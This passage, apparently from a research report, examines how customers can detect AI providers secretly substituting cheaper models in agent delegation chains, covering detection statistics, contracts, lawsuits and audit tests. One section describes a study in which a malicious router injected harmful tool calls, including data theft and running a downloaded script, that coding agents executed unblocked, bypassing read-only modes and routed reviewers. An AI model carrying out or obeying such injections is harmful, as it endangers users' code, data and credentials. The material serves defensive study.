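The bicycle maker asks a new question each time and has neither the sub-agent's instructions nor its tools, so it can't rerun a task on a trusted copy of the claimed model. It could compare this month's reports with last month's, but if the new ones are worse, the questions may have become harder or the research firm may have rewritten its own software.

Repeating a question doesn't help much in detecting a downgrade either, because the results can differ even when nothing has changed. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, gave agents the same question twice under the same conditions, and the two results disagreed in 13.0% of 3,652 pairs.

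Without a baseline, a calling agent may judge a sub-agent by its displayed name. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which a calling agent could consult four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal. When they swapped the labels for "same model family" and "different family" without changing the underlying models, the calling agent obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. A sub-agent with a secret bad goal is a more extreme case than a downgraded one, but a false name could lead a calling agent to trust either too much.

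### The arithmetic of a 20-step task

Suppose each of the sub-agent's 20 steps succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step spoils the report. The task then succeeds with probability p²⁰, which is 81.8% when p is 99%. If a weaker model with a 97% success rate per step handles all 20 steps, the task's success rate falls to 54.4%.

If the provider uses dilution and gives a random 10% of steps to the weaker model, the average step succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.988, and the task succeeds with probability 0.988²⁰, or 78.5%. About 88% of reports contain at least one step by the weaker model, but only about three more reports in every hundred fail than would without substitution.

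To notice this, the bicycle maker has to compare the success rate p₁ in one period with the rate p₂ in a later one. The number of tasks needed in each period is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ = 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate and z₂ = 0.842 for 80% power. For 81.8% and 78.5%, n is about 1,870. (A test that also looks for improvements needs about 2,370.) At ten reports per working day, each period would last almost nine months, and somebody would have to grade every report correctly. If the provider had used the weaker model for every step, about 33 reports in each period would have been enough.

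The research firm can see the individual steps, but this helps little. To tell a 99% success rate per step from 98.8%, it would have to grade about 33,600 steps in each period, which is every step in 1,680 tasks.

Steps in real tasks are not independent. If a router keeps each task on one model and sends 10% of tasks to the weaker one, the overall success rate is 79.0% and the bicycle maker needs about 2,590 tasks per period. Agents can also recover from a bad step, for instance by running another search, which would shrink the drop further.

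### Experiments that swap one agent's model

The calculation also treats every step as equally important. In several experiments that replaced some of the models in a multi-agent system, the effect on the final result varied greatly.

In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), Favreau, Lo and colleagues studied a system of five agents that operates an Android phone. One agent decides what to do next, while the others plan, track progress, read the screen and carry out the actions. The researchers replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B in different roles and ran 90 tasks twice. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested sub-agents of different sizes under an 8-billion-parameter calling agent on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants.

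Wang and Mannby had two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, answer questions from a store of files. They planted forged records next to the genuine one. Each forgery had two warning signs: it was older than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked a catalog line that all genuine records had. The calling agent had to delegate the search, either to a sub-agent as strong as itself or to a cheaper one (Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, respectively, for Claude Code).

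In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced individual members of a medical team of agents, including its safety reviewer, with the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 27B. They scored the team on diagnosis and medical ethics.

| What changed | Measure | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone system, deciding agent (Favreau and colleagues) | Tasks completed | 79.4% | 10.0% |
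| Phone system, all other agents | Tasks completed | 78.9% | 79.4% |
| GAIA, sub-agents cut from 32 to 1.7 billion parameters (*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*) | Score | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| Claude Code, searching sub-agent, five forged files (Wang and Mannby) | Wrong answers | 0 of 180 | 75 of 180 |
| Codex, searching sub-agent, one forged note | Wrong answers | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
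| Medical team, safety reviewer (Lu and colleagues) | Diagnostic accuracy | – | 0.01 lower |
| Medical team, safety reviewer | Ethics score | – | 0.08 lower |

A provider that downgraded the phone system's deciding agent would be caught within a day. Downgrading the other four agents made no measurable difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −6.1 to +7.2 points, and a three-point drop, like the one in the 20-step task, is well within that range.

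The flat GAIA scores also call for some caution, because all of them are low and they come from a calling agent that reasons before it acts. Without that reasoning, sub-agent size mattered more, and scores ranged from 7.9 to 13.3. *AOrchestra* (2026), which studied another system of this kind, found that different sub-agent models led to markedly different combinations of accuracy and cost.

A swap can even improve the result. When Lu and colleagues replaced one to three agents running GPT-5.4 with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, success on a set of office tasks rose by 1.5 to 6.5 points and token use rose by 19% to 73%. A customer who pays by the token might notice the increase, but the bicycle maker pays by the task and would not. On programming problems, though, success fell from 68.25% with one agent replaced to 57.75% with four.

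The forgery experiment is the most worrying for the bicycle maker, because its sub-agent also reads documents and reports on them. When Opus 5 read the five forged files itself, it pointed out the missing catalog line in all 180 trials and gave the wrong answer once. Haiku 4.5's summaries mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 trials. Opus 5 still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96, so some of the errors came from the calling agent.

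Errors also traveled further up the chain. In a simulation, five models combined reports from other agents without seeing the sources and repeated 751 of 757 errors. With honest reports, they made no mistakes in 780 trials.

Wang and Mannby designed forgeries that a careful reader would catch and a careless one would miss, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary documents. When they removed the forgeries, delegating to the weaker sub-agent caused no errors in 180 trials. Another type of forgery fooled even Codex's stronger model in 172 of 180 trials when it read the files itself. Still, a downgraded sub-agent could produce good reports for months and then fail on the first misleading document.

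### When a router changes the answer

Tampering can pass through just as easily. In July 2026, Fu and colleagues published a test of whether changes made by a router alter what coding agents execute. They placed their own router between the models and four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, split evenly among calls that run harmful code, add bugs, steal private data or install compromised software. The agents worked on three real programming issues from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from GitHub projects. In each run, the router injected one malicious call at a random point and otherwise replayed recorded model answers, so that differences between runs came from the injection.

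The router injected malicious calls in four ways: it replaced the whole answer with the call, added the call to the genuine answer, rewrote the explanation to match the call, or generated a new answer by mixing the model's token probabilities with and without the malicious instruction. Each combination of agent and method had 1,200 runs, and no agent blocked any injected call.

More restrictive settings didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction exists only in the instructions to the model, so the software still executed the injected calls. Some agents can have a model review risky actions first, but those review requests went through the same router.

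The tasks mostly went on as before. In the runs that varied the model behind Claude Code, replacing one answer reduced task success by 0.91 percentage points with each of two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. With only three tasks, the difference between the models may not mean much. In one run, on a bug in the code-checking tool SQLFluff, the agent executed an injected command at turn 4 that downloaded and ran a script. The rest of the debugging session looked plausible.

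Additional defenses worked only partly. A separate reviewing model, which the agent reached without going through the router, blocked 39% to 64% of the malicious calls. A list of approved web domains and software packages blocked 31% to 44%. Both also stopped harmless actions, which made up 9% to 53% of everything blocked. The experiment shows that these agents have little protection against a malicious router. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the results don't show how common such attacks are in practice.

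### Is it enough to check the result?

When code has good tests, it matters little which model wrote it, because the caller can check the work. Suppose a caller tests every result and reruns the failures. It needs an average of 1.22 attempts per task at a success rate of 81.8%, and 1.27 at the diluted service's 78.5%, which is about 4% more. The test results also give the caller a growing baseline without extra work.

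The forgery experiment supports the objection too. The attack did not work on a code repository, where a single text search can settle the question. When the five models that combined reports also received the source records, their errors fell to zero, even though the agents below them were still wrong. In a separate test outside the simulation, even a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced wrong answers from 15 of 40 to 1 of 40.

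Checking a research report is much harder. To confirm which battery suppliers face new export rules, the bicycle maker would have to read the regulations and the suppliers' filings, which is most of the work it paid for. If it checked only one report in ten, it would have to buy about 18,700 in each period to get the 1,870 graded reports it needs. Spot checks are also poor at finding rare errors, and on ordinary documents Haiku 4.5 would have looked as reliable as Opus 5.

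Another weakness of tests is that they usually check only whether the requested work was done. A coding agent can run a malicious command and still fix the bug and pass the tests afterward. Changes in safety behavior are easy to miss for a similar reason. A hospital that tested the medical team only on diagnoses would see a loss of 0.01 after the safety reviewer was swapped and might consider the swap harmless, even though the ethics score had fallen by eight times as much.

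The caller could ask other agents for a second opinion, but this helps only if it acts on what they report. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, calling agents followed the risky sub-agent in 72.0% of the cases in which another sub-agent had contradicted it. If the second opinion comes from a rented model, the caller also has to know which model gave it and whether a router changed the answer.

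## Why a provider would serve something else

AI providers usually charge a fixed price per token, and the customer can't see which model answered. A provider therefore has a reason to cheat, because it earns more on every request it sends to a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes this problem as moral hazard, the economists' term for a situation in which one party pays for an effort it can't observe.

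In one example, a healthcare company buys summaries of medical notes and wants the most advanced model used for all of them. The seller could send some notes to a cheaper model, and the company would probably blame any poor summary on chance, since the answers vary anyway. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that an agent paid by the token also gains from long answers and from "overthinking" simple problems.

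We can't infer from incentives alone that any particular provider cheats, but they do suggest where to look, because the temptation to cheat depends on a few quantities we can estimate.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a provider handles N requests, secretly diverts a fraction ε of them to a cheaper model, and saves s on each. It gains εNs. Let p be the chance that someone catches it and L what it then loses in fines, refunds and future business. A provider that cares only about expected profit will cheat if

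εNs > pL

If a provider diverts a fraction ε = 0.1 of one million requests to a cheaper model and saves one cent on each, it gains $1,000. A loss of about $1,050 is enough to deter it if the chance of being caught, p, is 95%, but the loss has to be about $5,300 if p is 19%. p depends mainly on how many test questions the customer sends and how different the two models are. A provider that lowers ε gains less but is also harder to catch.

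This version of the condition assumes that the provider keeps what it saved even when someone catches it. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with companies that train models for others, assumes instead that a cheater gets the gain only if it escapes detection. The penalty then has to exceed the gain multiplied by (1 − p)/p. For the $1,000 gain, that is about $53 at p = 0.95 and about $4,260 at p = 0.19. Making cheaters return the money therefore reduces the required penalty by a much larger proportion when detection is likely. In the paper's example, an auditor rechecks 10 of 200 recorded steps. The penalty has to be 19 times the gain if the company falsified only one step, and 1.45 times if it falsified ten.

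A buyer can also deter cheating by holding money that a cheater would lose. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes this for a network in which strangers' computers run models for pay. The network holds each payment for some days, and a worker caught cheating loses its deposit and all the pay it is still owed. Suppose a worker is owed for 1,000 jobs, cheating on a job would save it that job's entire pay, and audits detect 90% of the cheating they examine. Even without a deposit, auditing one job in 900 would make cheating unprofitable on average. New workers have no unpaid earnings to lose yet, so the network audits them intensively, which also stops a cheater from simply starting again under another name.

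A large L would also penalize honest providers, though, because some accusations are false. The research firm's 200-question test raised a false alarm 5% of the time. If every alarm cost a provider the pay from 1,000 jobs, few honest companies would accept the terms. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* treats lowering the rate of false accusations as the main remaining engineering problem.

### How much a swap saves

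The table uses current prices to show possible values of s for a request with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a plausible size for one step of a sub-agent's work. The prices come from OpenAI's price list, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the DeepSeek peak rates given earlier.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Price of the request, claimed model | Price, substitute | Saving s | Gain on 1 million requests at ε = 0.1 |
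|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 6.5¢ | 0.07¢ | 6.4¢ | $6,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | 6.5¢ | 1.3¢ | 5.2¢ | $5,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | 5.2¢ | 1.3¢ | 3.9¢ | $3,900 |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 1.3¢ | 0.07¢ | 1.2¢ | $1,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.73¢ | 0.18¢ | 0.55¢ | $550 |

So a saving of one cent per request is realistic, and a reseller of the most expensive models could save several times as much. The saving is somewhat smaller on long tasks, because an agent resends much of the same text at every step and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input. If 3,000 of the 4,000 input tokens were cached, swapping Astra for Sol would save about 3 cents instead of 5.2.

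These savings apply to a router or research firm that pays list prices and bills its customer for the claimed model. A company that runs the models itself saves only the difference in running costs, which it normally doesn't publish. For quantization, this difference depends heavily on how busy the machines are. The gain in speed can almost disappear when a model serves many requests at once, so a busy provider that secretly quantizes might save memory but very little computing time.

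### Several sellers in one chain

The research firm, the router and the inference provider each sell access to a model their customer can't see, so the condition applies to each of them separately. If each diverted a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, about 27% of the bicycle maker's requests wouldn't reach the model it was promised.

Having several sellers in the chain also makes it harder to punish the right company. Suppose the bicycle maker's tests catch a downgrade 95% of the time but can't show which of the three sellers caused it, so it penalizes one at random. The guilty company then faces only a 32% chance of a penalty, and the penalty needed to deter the $1,000 cheat rises from about $1,050 to about $3,160.

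*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for keeping supply chains accountable, describes a best case in which several companies falsify one event together and split a fixed gain. Each has less to gain, so a smaller penalty deters it. Three companies sharing $1,000 at p = 0.95 would each need to risk only about $350. If each company instead gets the full gain, the penalty per company returns to about $1,050. This second case fits a chain of model sellers better, because each seller saves on its own bill without the others' help.

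An honest research firm may also resell a downgrade without knowing it. The firm could test its suppliers, but it would pay for the tests while the bicycle maker got most of the benefit. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) applies the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams to this kind of situation. An effort is worthwhile for the group if its total benefit exceeds its cost, but whoever makes the effort compares the cost only with their own share of the benefit. If testing costs the research firm $500 a month and prevents $2,000 of damage, only a fifth of which would fall on the firm, then the firm spends $500 to save $400.

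Malenfant tested whether AI agents reason in this way, using a text game in which an agent could take an easy reward or pay to uncover a hidden danger to another agent. When the other players followed a script, GPT-5.6 Sol never paid if its share of the benefit was slightly too small to make paying worthwhile, and always paid if the share was slightly more than enough. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3%. Without the script, Fable 5 was less generous and stopped paying as the price rose. A sub-agent's willingness to check its suppliers may therefore depend on which model it runs on, and a supplier might have changed that model.

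### Motives other than a lower bill

When a provider's machines are full, it has to turn requests away, make customers wait, or answer with a smaller model that needs less hardware. Using the smaller model earns the provider the whole profit on a request it would otherwise lose, so s is higher at busy hours than an estimate based on running costs alone. Customers who test a service only at quiet times would miss this kind of substitution.

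Customers also pay for speed. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast. Smaller models usually answer faster, so a dishonest reseller could charge extra for a fast mode and serve a weaker model instead. A customer who measured only the response time would not notice the substitution.

Some model switches are safeguards against misuse, meant to avoid helping with an attack rather than to save money. Anthropic announces its fallbacks on the product page for Fable 5.2 and lets security teams and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. A provider switching models for this reason can fully disclose it, and a fine for switching would only discourage the safeguard.

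Companies that want to stop rivals from copying their models have more reason to keep substitutions secret. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. If the owner secretly weakens some of those answers, the copier may train on them without noticing, whereas announcing the switch would let the copier discard them. It isn't clear how far this motive has affected real services. *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator*, an unofficial website, lists distillation-type requests among those that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 mentions cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but not distillation.

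A criminal who runs a router might make $20,000 from one altered tool call that steals a company's payment credentials, which is 20 times what the cost-cutting provider in the example earns by downgrading 100,000 answers. The thief needs to change only one answer in a million, so the quality of the service stays the same and a statistical test would almost certainly miss the change. A thief who plans to disappear afterwards also has no future business to lose, so only criminal penalties can deter them.

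### Paying for good answers

A buyer can try to remove a profit-seeking provider's incentive to substitute by paying for good answers instead of tokens. Suppose the research firm can mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and pays t for a pass and nothing for a fail. The claimed model passes 80% of the time, and a substitute that costs one cent less per answer to run passes 76% of the time. The provider will choose the claimed model if the extra pay it can expect, t × (0.80 − 0.76), is at least one cent, so t must be at least 25 cents. At that rate, the firm pays an honest provider an average of 20 cents per answer to prevent a substitution that would save the provider one cent. If the substitute passed only half the time, about 3.3 cents per pass would be enough.

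This is the simplest case of the setting that Saig and colleagues study. In the general version, an automatic evaluator scores each answer, the provider can choose among several models, and the buyer commits in advance to a payment for each score. Payments can't be negative, so the buyer can't fine the provider. The buyer only needs to know an upper limit b on how much more the claimed model costs the provider than the cheapest alternative.

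The main result is that the cheapest contracts are statistical tests multiplied by a constant. A test for the claimed model, based on the score, can wrongly accept a substitute, with probability A, or wrongly reject the claimed model, with probability B. The contract with the smallest maximum payment pays at most b/(1 − A − B), using the test with the smallest A + B against the substitute that is hardest to detect. The contract with the smallest average payment costs b/(1 − A/(1 − B)), using the test that minimizes A/(1 − B). The buyer therefore has to pay more when the models are harder to distinguish. In the example, A = 0.76, B = 0.20 and b is one cent, so the formulas give 25 cents and 20 cents.

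Saig and colleagues also calculated contracts for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama. On two sets of programming problems, a client that didn't know the provider's exact costs had to pay about 15% more. The easier set needed the more expensive contract, because the small models did almost as well on it as the large one. For conversations scored from 1 to 10, two of the three kinds of contract they tried paid nothing for the worst answers, a base rate for ordinary ones and a bonus for the best.

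Their weakest assumption is that the buyer knows how often each model gets each score on the buyer's kind of task. The researchers took these figures from public benchmarks and acknowledge that real requests vary much more. The bicycle maker has no such figures because it asks a new question every time.

Paying by the batch costs less than paying by the answer, but it can make dilution profitable again. Suppose the research firm pays a bonus for every batch of 200 answers if more than 150 are correct. The claimed model earns the bonus about 95% of the time and the substitute about 60%. Using the substitute for the whole batch saves the provider $2, so a bonus of about $5.70 deters it, at an average cost of 2.7 cents per answer. But using the substitute for half the batch saves the provider $1 and lowers its expected bonus by only about 70 cents. To make every level of dilution unprofitable,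 the bonus has to be about $13.50, which costs an average of 6.4 cents per answer. That is still much cheaper than paying by the answer, where mixing models gives the provider no advantage.

### Checking only when it is worth it

Good evaluation costs money as well. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the buyer start with a cheap, rough check and use its result to decide whether to pay for a better one. The cost of checking can use up the whole benefit of a deal. In one example from the paper, good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the provider $1, but the only check that reveals good work costs another $1, so nothing is left for the buyer.

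The researchers tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions, with three OpenAI models. The cheap check measured whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for a long answer without further inspection, sent short answers to the human judge, and paid 47 cents for those that beat the reference. This left the buyer 14% better off than under the best contract without a choice of checks, although the researchers had to assume that a winning answer is worth $2.

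The researchers show that a computer can find the best contract efficiently if the provider has only a few models to choose from, or if the two checks are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. In general, even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast enough for large cases. Random inspection produces a paradox similar to the one in the deterrence condition. The buyer can inspect more and more rarely by promising a larger and larger payment for good results, until inspection costs almost nothing and the provider has a small chance of a very large payment. The researchers rule this out either by not letting the buyer commit to inspection rates or by requiring that inspections can only reduce the payment.

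The model allows only one second opinion. A more serious weakness is that the buyer must know the distribution of scores each possible substitute would get on both checks before writing the contract.

### Contracts for a hidden choice of model and effort

Sreenivas and Larson study a situation closer to the research firm's, in which an agent secretly chooses both a model and how many tokens to use. They assume that quality rises quickly, then levels off, following q = M(1 − e^(−kx)), where x is the number of tokens, M is the model's maximum accuracy and k is how fast quality approaches that maximum. The buyer gives the agent a share α of the value of the result. When the share is small, the agent uses the cheaper model. It switches to the better model at the share where the extra quality covers the extra cost, if such a share exists.

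In a calculation for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on competition mathematics, an agent would switch to the better model once the buyer gave it 37% of the value. An agent that learned by trial and error switched at 41%. For another pair of models, the calculated share was 133%, so the agent would choose the cheaper model even if the buyer gave it all of the value. A buyer that insisted on the better model in that case would be asking for something that costs more than it is worth.

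The calculated and learned values agree fairly well, but the researchers chose most of the better models' costs so that a switching point would exist, so the percentages are weak evidence about real prices. The most important assumption for a delegation chain is that the buyer can check quality for free, which is far from true of a research report. If the bicycle maker could check quality for free, such a contract would also help by giving the research firm its own reason to check the router and provider, since the firm would lose money on a poor report.

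### Customers who can leave at any time

Most customers can stop using an AI service whenever they like, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can make an otherwise effective contract fail. Suppose a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, as someone who needs a single proof might. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, so its profit depends only on the cost of reaching that success. In data from a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 cost about 3.4 times as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded 1.22 times as often, so reaching the first success with Opus costs about 2.75 times as much.

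Making payment conditional on every answer being good also fails. If the customer leaves after the first bad answer, the customer never pays anything, so the provider might as well use the cheapest model.

Their solution keeps a running score M, starting at 1, that compares how well the two models explain the results so far. For models that pass 80% and 76% of the time, each pass multiplies M by 0.76/0.80 = 0.95 and each failure multiplies it by 0.24/0.20 = 1.2. When the customer leaves, it pays a fixed amount if M is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. If eight of ten answers pass, M is about 0.96 and the provider gets paid, but if only seven pass, M is about 1.21 and it gets nothing. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no contract with a lower maximum payment can keep the provider honest regardless of when the customer leaves.

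Under this rule, an honest provider receives nothing if the first answer fails and the customer leaves at once. The claimed model's answers fail 20% of the time. The customer can instead promise to pay unless M exceeds 20, which limits an honest provider's chance of going unpaid to at most 5%, no matter when the customer leaves. The fixed payment then has to be larger, because a cheating provider would also get paid more often.

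The customer can use a version of this rule without knowing the substitute's success rate. It bets against the promised quality level and treats its winnings as evidence that quality has fallen short. With a promised level of 80% and a stake of 0.25, the winnings are multiplied by the same factors, 1.2 and 0.95. Other stakes require a higher payment, though in the researchers' tests a stake close to the ideal one raised it only slightly.

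The weakest assumption here is that customers have bargaining power. A large hospital group might persuade a provider to accept such terms, but a small research firm that buys through a router's website has to accept the posted price. Velasevic and colleagues suggest that customers could band together. They also plan for a customer who leaves at the worst possible moment, which makes the contract more expensive than it would need to be for most real customers.

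All of these contracts base payment on measured quality, regardless of which model is used. If a substitute scores as well as the claimed model, the provider collects the full payment. That would be fine for many buyers, but a hospital worried about a swapped safety reviewer would have to base payment on ethics scores as well as correct diagnoses.

### Reputation and repeat business

Most providers want to keep their customers, which can make L much larger than any fine. Suppose the research firm spends $13,000 a month on a million requests and the provider keeps 10% of that as profit. If the firm left, the provider would lose $15,600 in profit over the next year. Cheating for a month to save $1,000 would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below about 6.4%. The risk of losing future profit is probably the strongest reason to expect honesty from well-known providers with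 large, long-term customers.

*ECO/CPO-DAG* goes further and claims that repeated dealings only strengthen deterrence. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, found an exception in services where providers lock up cryptocurrency as a deposit, a checker reruns some of the requests, and a provider caught cheating loses a fraction of its deposit. If the fraction is 20%, a deposit of $100 falls to $80 after the first penalty and $64 after the second. The penalties keep shrinking, but the provider saves the same amount every time it cheats. A deposit just large enough to deter cheating once is therefore too small to deter it over a long period.

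They calculate that the deposit has to be larger by a factor of 1 + δca/(1 − δ), where c is the share of requests checked, a is the fraction of the deposit lost, and δ is the chance that the provider is still in business the next day. With δ = 0.95, c = 0.01 and a = 0.2, this adds only 3.8%. However, they estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of providers leave per day, which would put δ at around 0.985 to 0.995 and raise the addition to roughly 13% to 39%. Their remedy is to check providers with a bad record more often and penalize them more heavily, and to delay withdrawals of deposits. In simulations, this reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. Taking the whole deposit at the first offense closes the gap completely. Losing a customer for good has the same effect, so the two papers disagree less than they first appear to.

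Reputation deters cheating only if customers know which provider to blame. OpenRouter's default settings choose among providers mostly by price, and many customers may never learn which one answered them. A provider that cheated could therefore gain business by passing on part of the saving. A 20% price cut would make it 56% more likely to be chosen relative to a rival whose price stayed the same.

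Public scorecards could help by letting every customer see a bad result. If 50 customers like the research firm left because of one published test, the provider would lose $780,000 in yearly profit instead of the $15,600 from losing one. The customers could also share the cost of a 10,000-question test. Scorecards would give buyers information they can't get from prices, which were almost no guide to a provider's accuracy in the comparison by He and colleagues. However, a provider that recognizes the test questions can still score well by answering them with the claimed model.

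### Contracts and courts

A customer can sue a provider for breaking a promise, but the promise has to be specific. A contract that names a fixed model version and numerical precision is much easier to enforce than one that offers "our best model." Published terms can also protect the provider. Anthropic's product page says that Opus may answer flagged questions, so a customer who received such an answer would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had hidden the possibility.

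At least one lawsuit directly alleges model substitution. Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026) reports that customers of the AI search company Perplexity filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Northern California in June 2026. They allege that Perplexity sharply reduced access to its Deep Research feature for subscribers paying $20 a month and rerouted their questions through less capable models without adequate disclosure. *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the two users who brought the case also allege that the company cut the service in the middle of fixed-term subscriptions without notice.

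The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* reports that a customer, Karl Kahn, is suing Anthropic, claiming that its "5x" and "20x" subscriptions provide far less use than their names imply. Anthropic declined to comment, and the claims are unproven. Mealey's *Man Claims Anthropic’s Upgraded Subscriptions Don’t Provide Advertised Access* (2026) adds that the suit relies partly on California's unfair competition law. A customer who paid for one model and received another might be able to make the same kind of claim, because it depends on what the company advertised.

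Class actions matter because few people would go to court alone over a $20 subscription. Combining many thousands of subscribers' claims can make L large enough for a company to notice. But in both cases, consumers are suing a company they bought from directly. The bicycle maker has a contract only with the research firm. If an inference provider two steps away swapped the model, the bicycle maker would probably have to pursue the research firm, which would then have to pursue the router, which would have to pursue the provider. At each step, the customer would need evidence of which model had run.

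## Testing a model from its answers

A customer can collect some of that evidence on its own by sending prompts and studying the answers. The research firm can do this because it decides what its sub-agent sends through the router, but the bicycle maker can't because it only hands over whole tasks.

The tests below can all show that a service behaves differently from the claimed model or from how the service behaved before. Some can also suggest which other model is answering.

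### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Two honest answers to the same prompt usually differ, so a tester has to compare whole collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a reference endpoint, which is a trusted source of the claimed model's answers. For an open-weight model, the tester can run the published weights on a rented machine. The test has four steps:

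1. Choose about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used short snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue the paragraph.
2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from the provider and ten from the reference endpoint, with the same sampling settings.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Check whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.

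The last step uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the provider's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two of the provider's answers, but a reference answer and a provider answer agree at only 10. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. If the provider were serving the claimed model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To see how large the MMD could be by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the test flags a difference.

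With about 250 answers from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that let a company recognize its own text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of code, even though the test prompts were unrelated to code.

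Many providers return plain text without marking where each token begins, so the tester has to compare characters, which is harder. With character comparison, the test always detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but detected an 8-bit version only 7% of the time. It always distinguished models from different families. If a seller replaced one Llama model with a close relative, such as the 8-billion-parameter version with the 70-billion one, the test detected the change about three times out of four.

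In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint passed if its answers matched those from either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's released weights. Eleven failed. Perplexity failed every test and Amazon had several failures, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed everything. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Gao's co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together, as disclosed in the paper.

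Those results describe services as they were more than two years ago, and they don't show that anyone swapped a model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its sample answers were also less varied than the original's. A service that ran the right weights but ignored the requested temperature could produce the same pattern. A large MMD doesn't necessarily mean worse answers either. On a programming test, MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences.

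The test is poor at detecting dilution. Dilution multiplies the differences between two models by ε, so it multiplies the MMD, which is a squared distance, by ε². At ε = 0.1, the example's MMD of 4 would fall to 0.04.

### Log probabilities from the provider

If a provider returns log probabilities, a tester can learn a lot from a single token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. They repeat this ten times at the start and ten times later. For each of the n tokens that appear, they calculate the average log probability in each period, a₁ and a₂, and then average the differences:

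S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁ − a₂|

If two tokens had averages of −0.11 and −2.81 in the first period and −0.15 and −2.60 in the second, S would be (0.04 + 0.21)/2 = 0.125. As before, shuffling the requests between the periods shows how large S could be by chance.

One letter is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually change nearly all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities even for an unrelated prompt. In a test on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, Log Probability Tracking had an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. AUC is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Log Probability Tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, sending its prompt once an hour costs 14 cents a year, while sending the 25 prompts of Model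 Equality Testing as often costs $146.

At that price, the researchers could monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless, because the tokens' names changed but their probabilities didn't.

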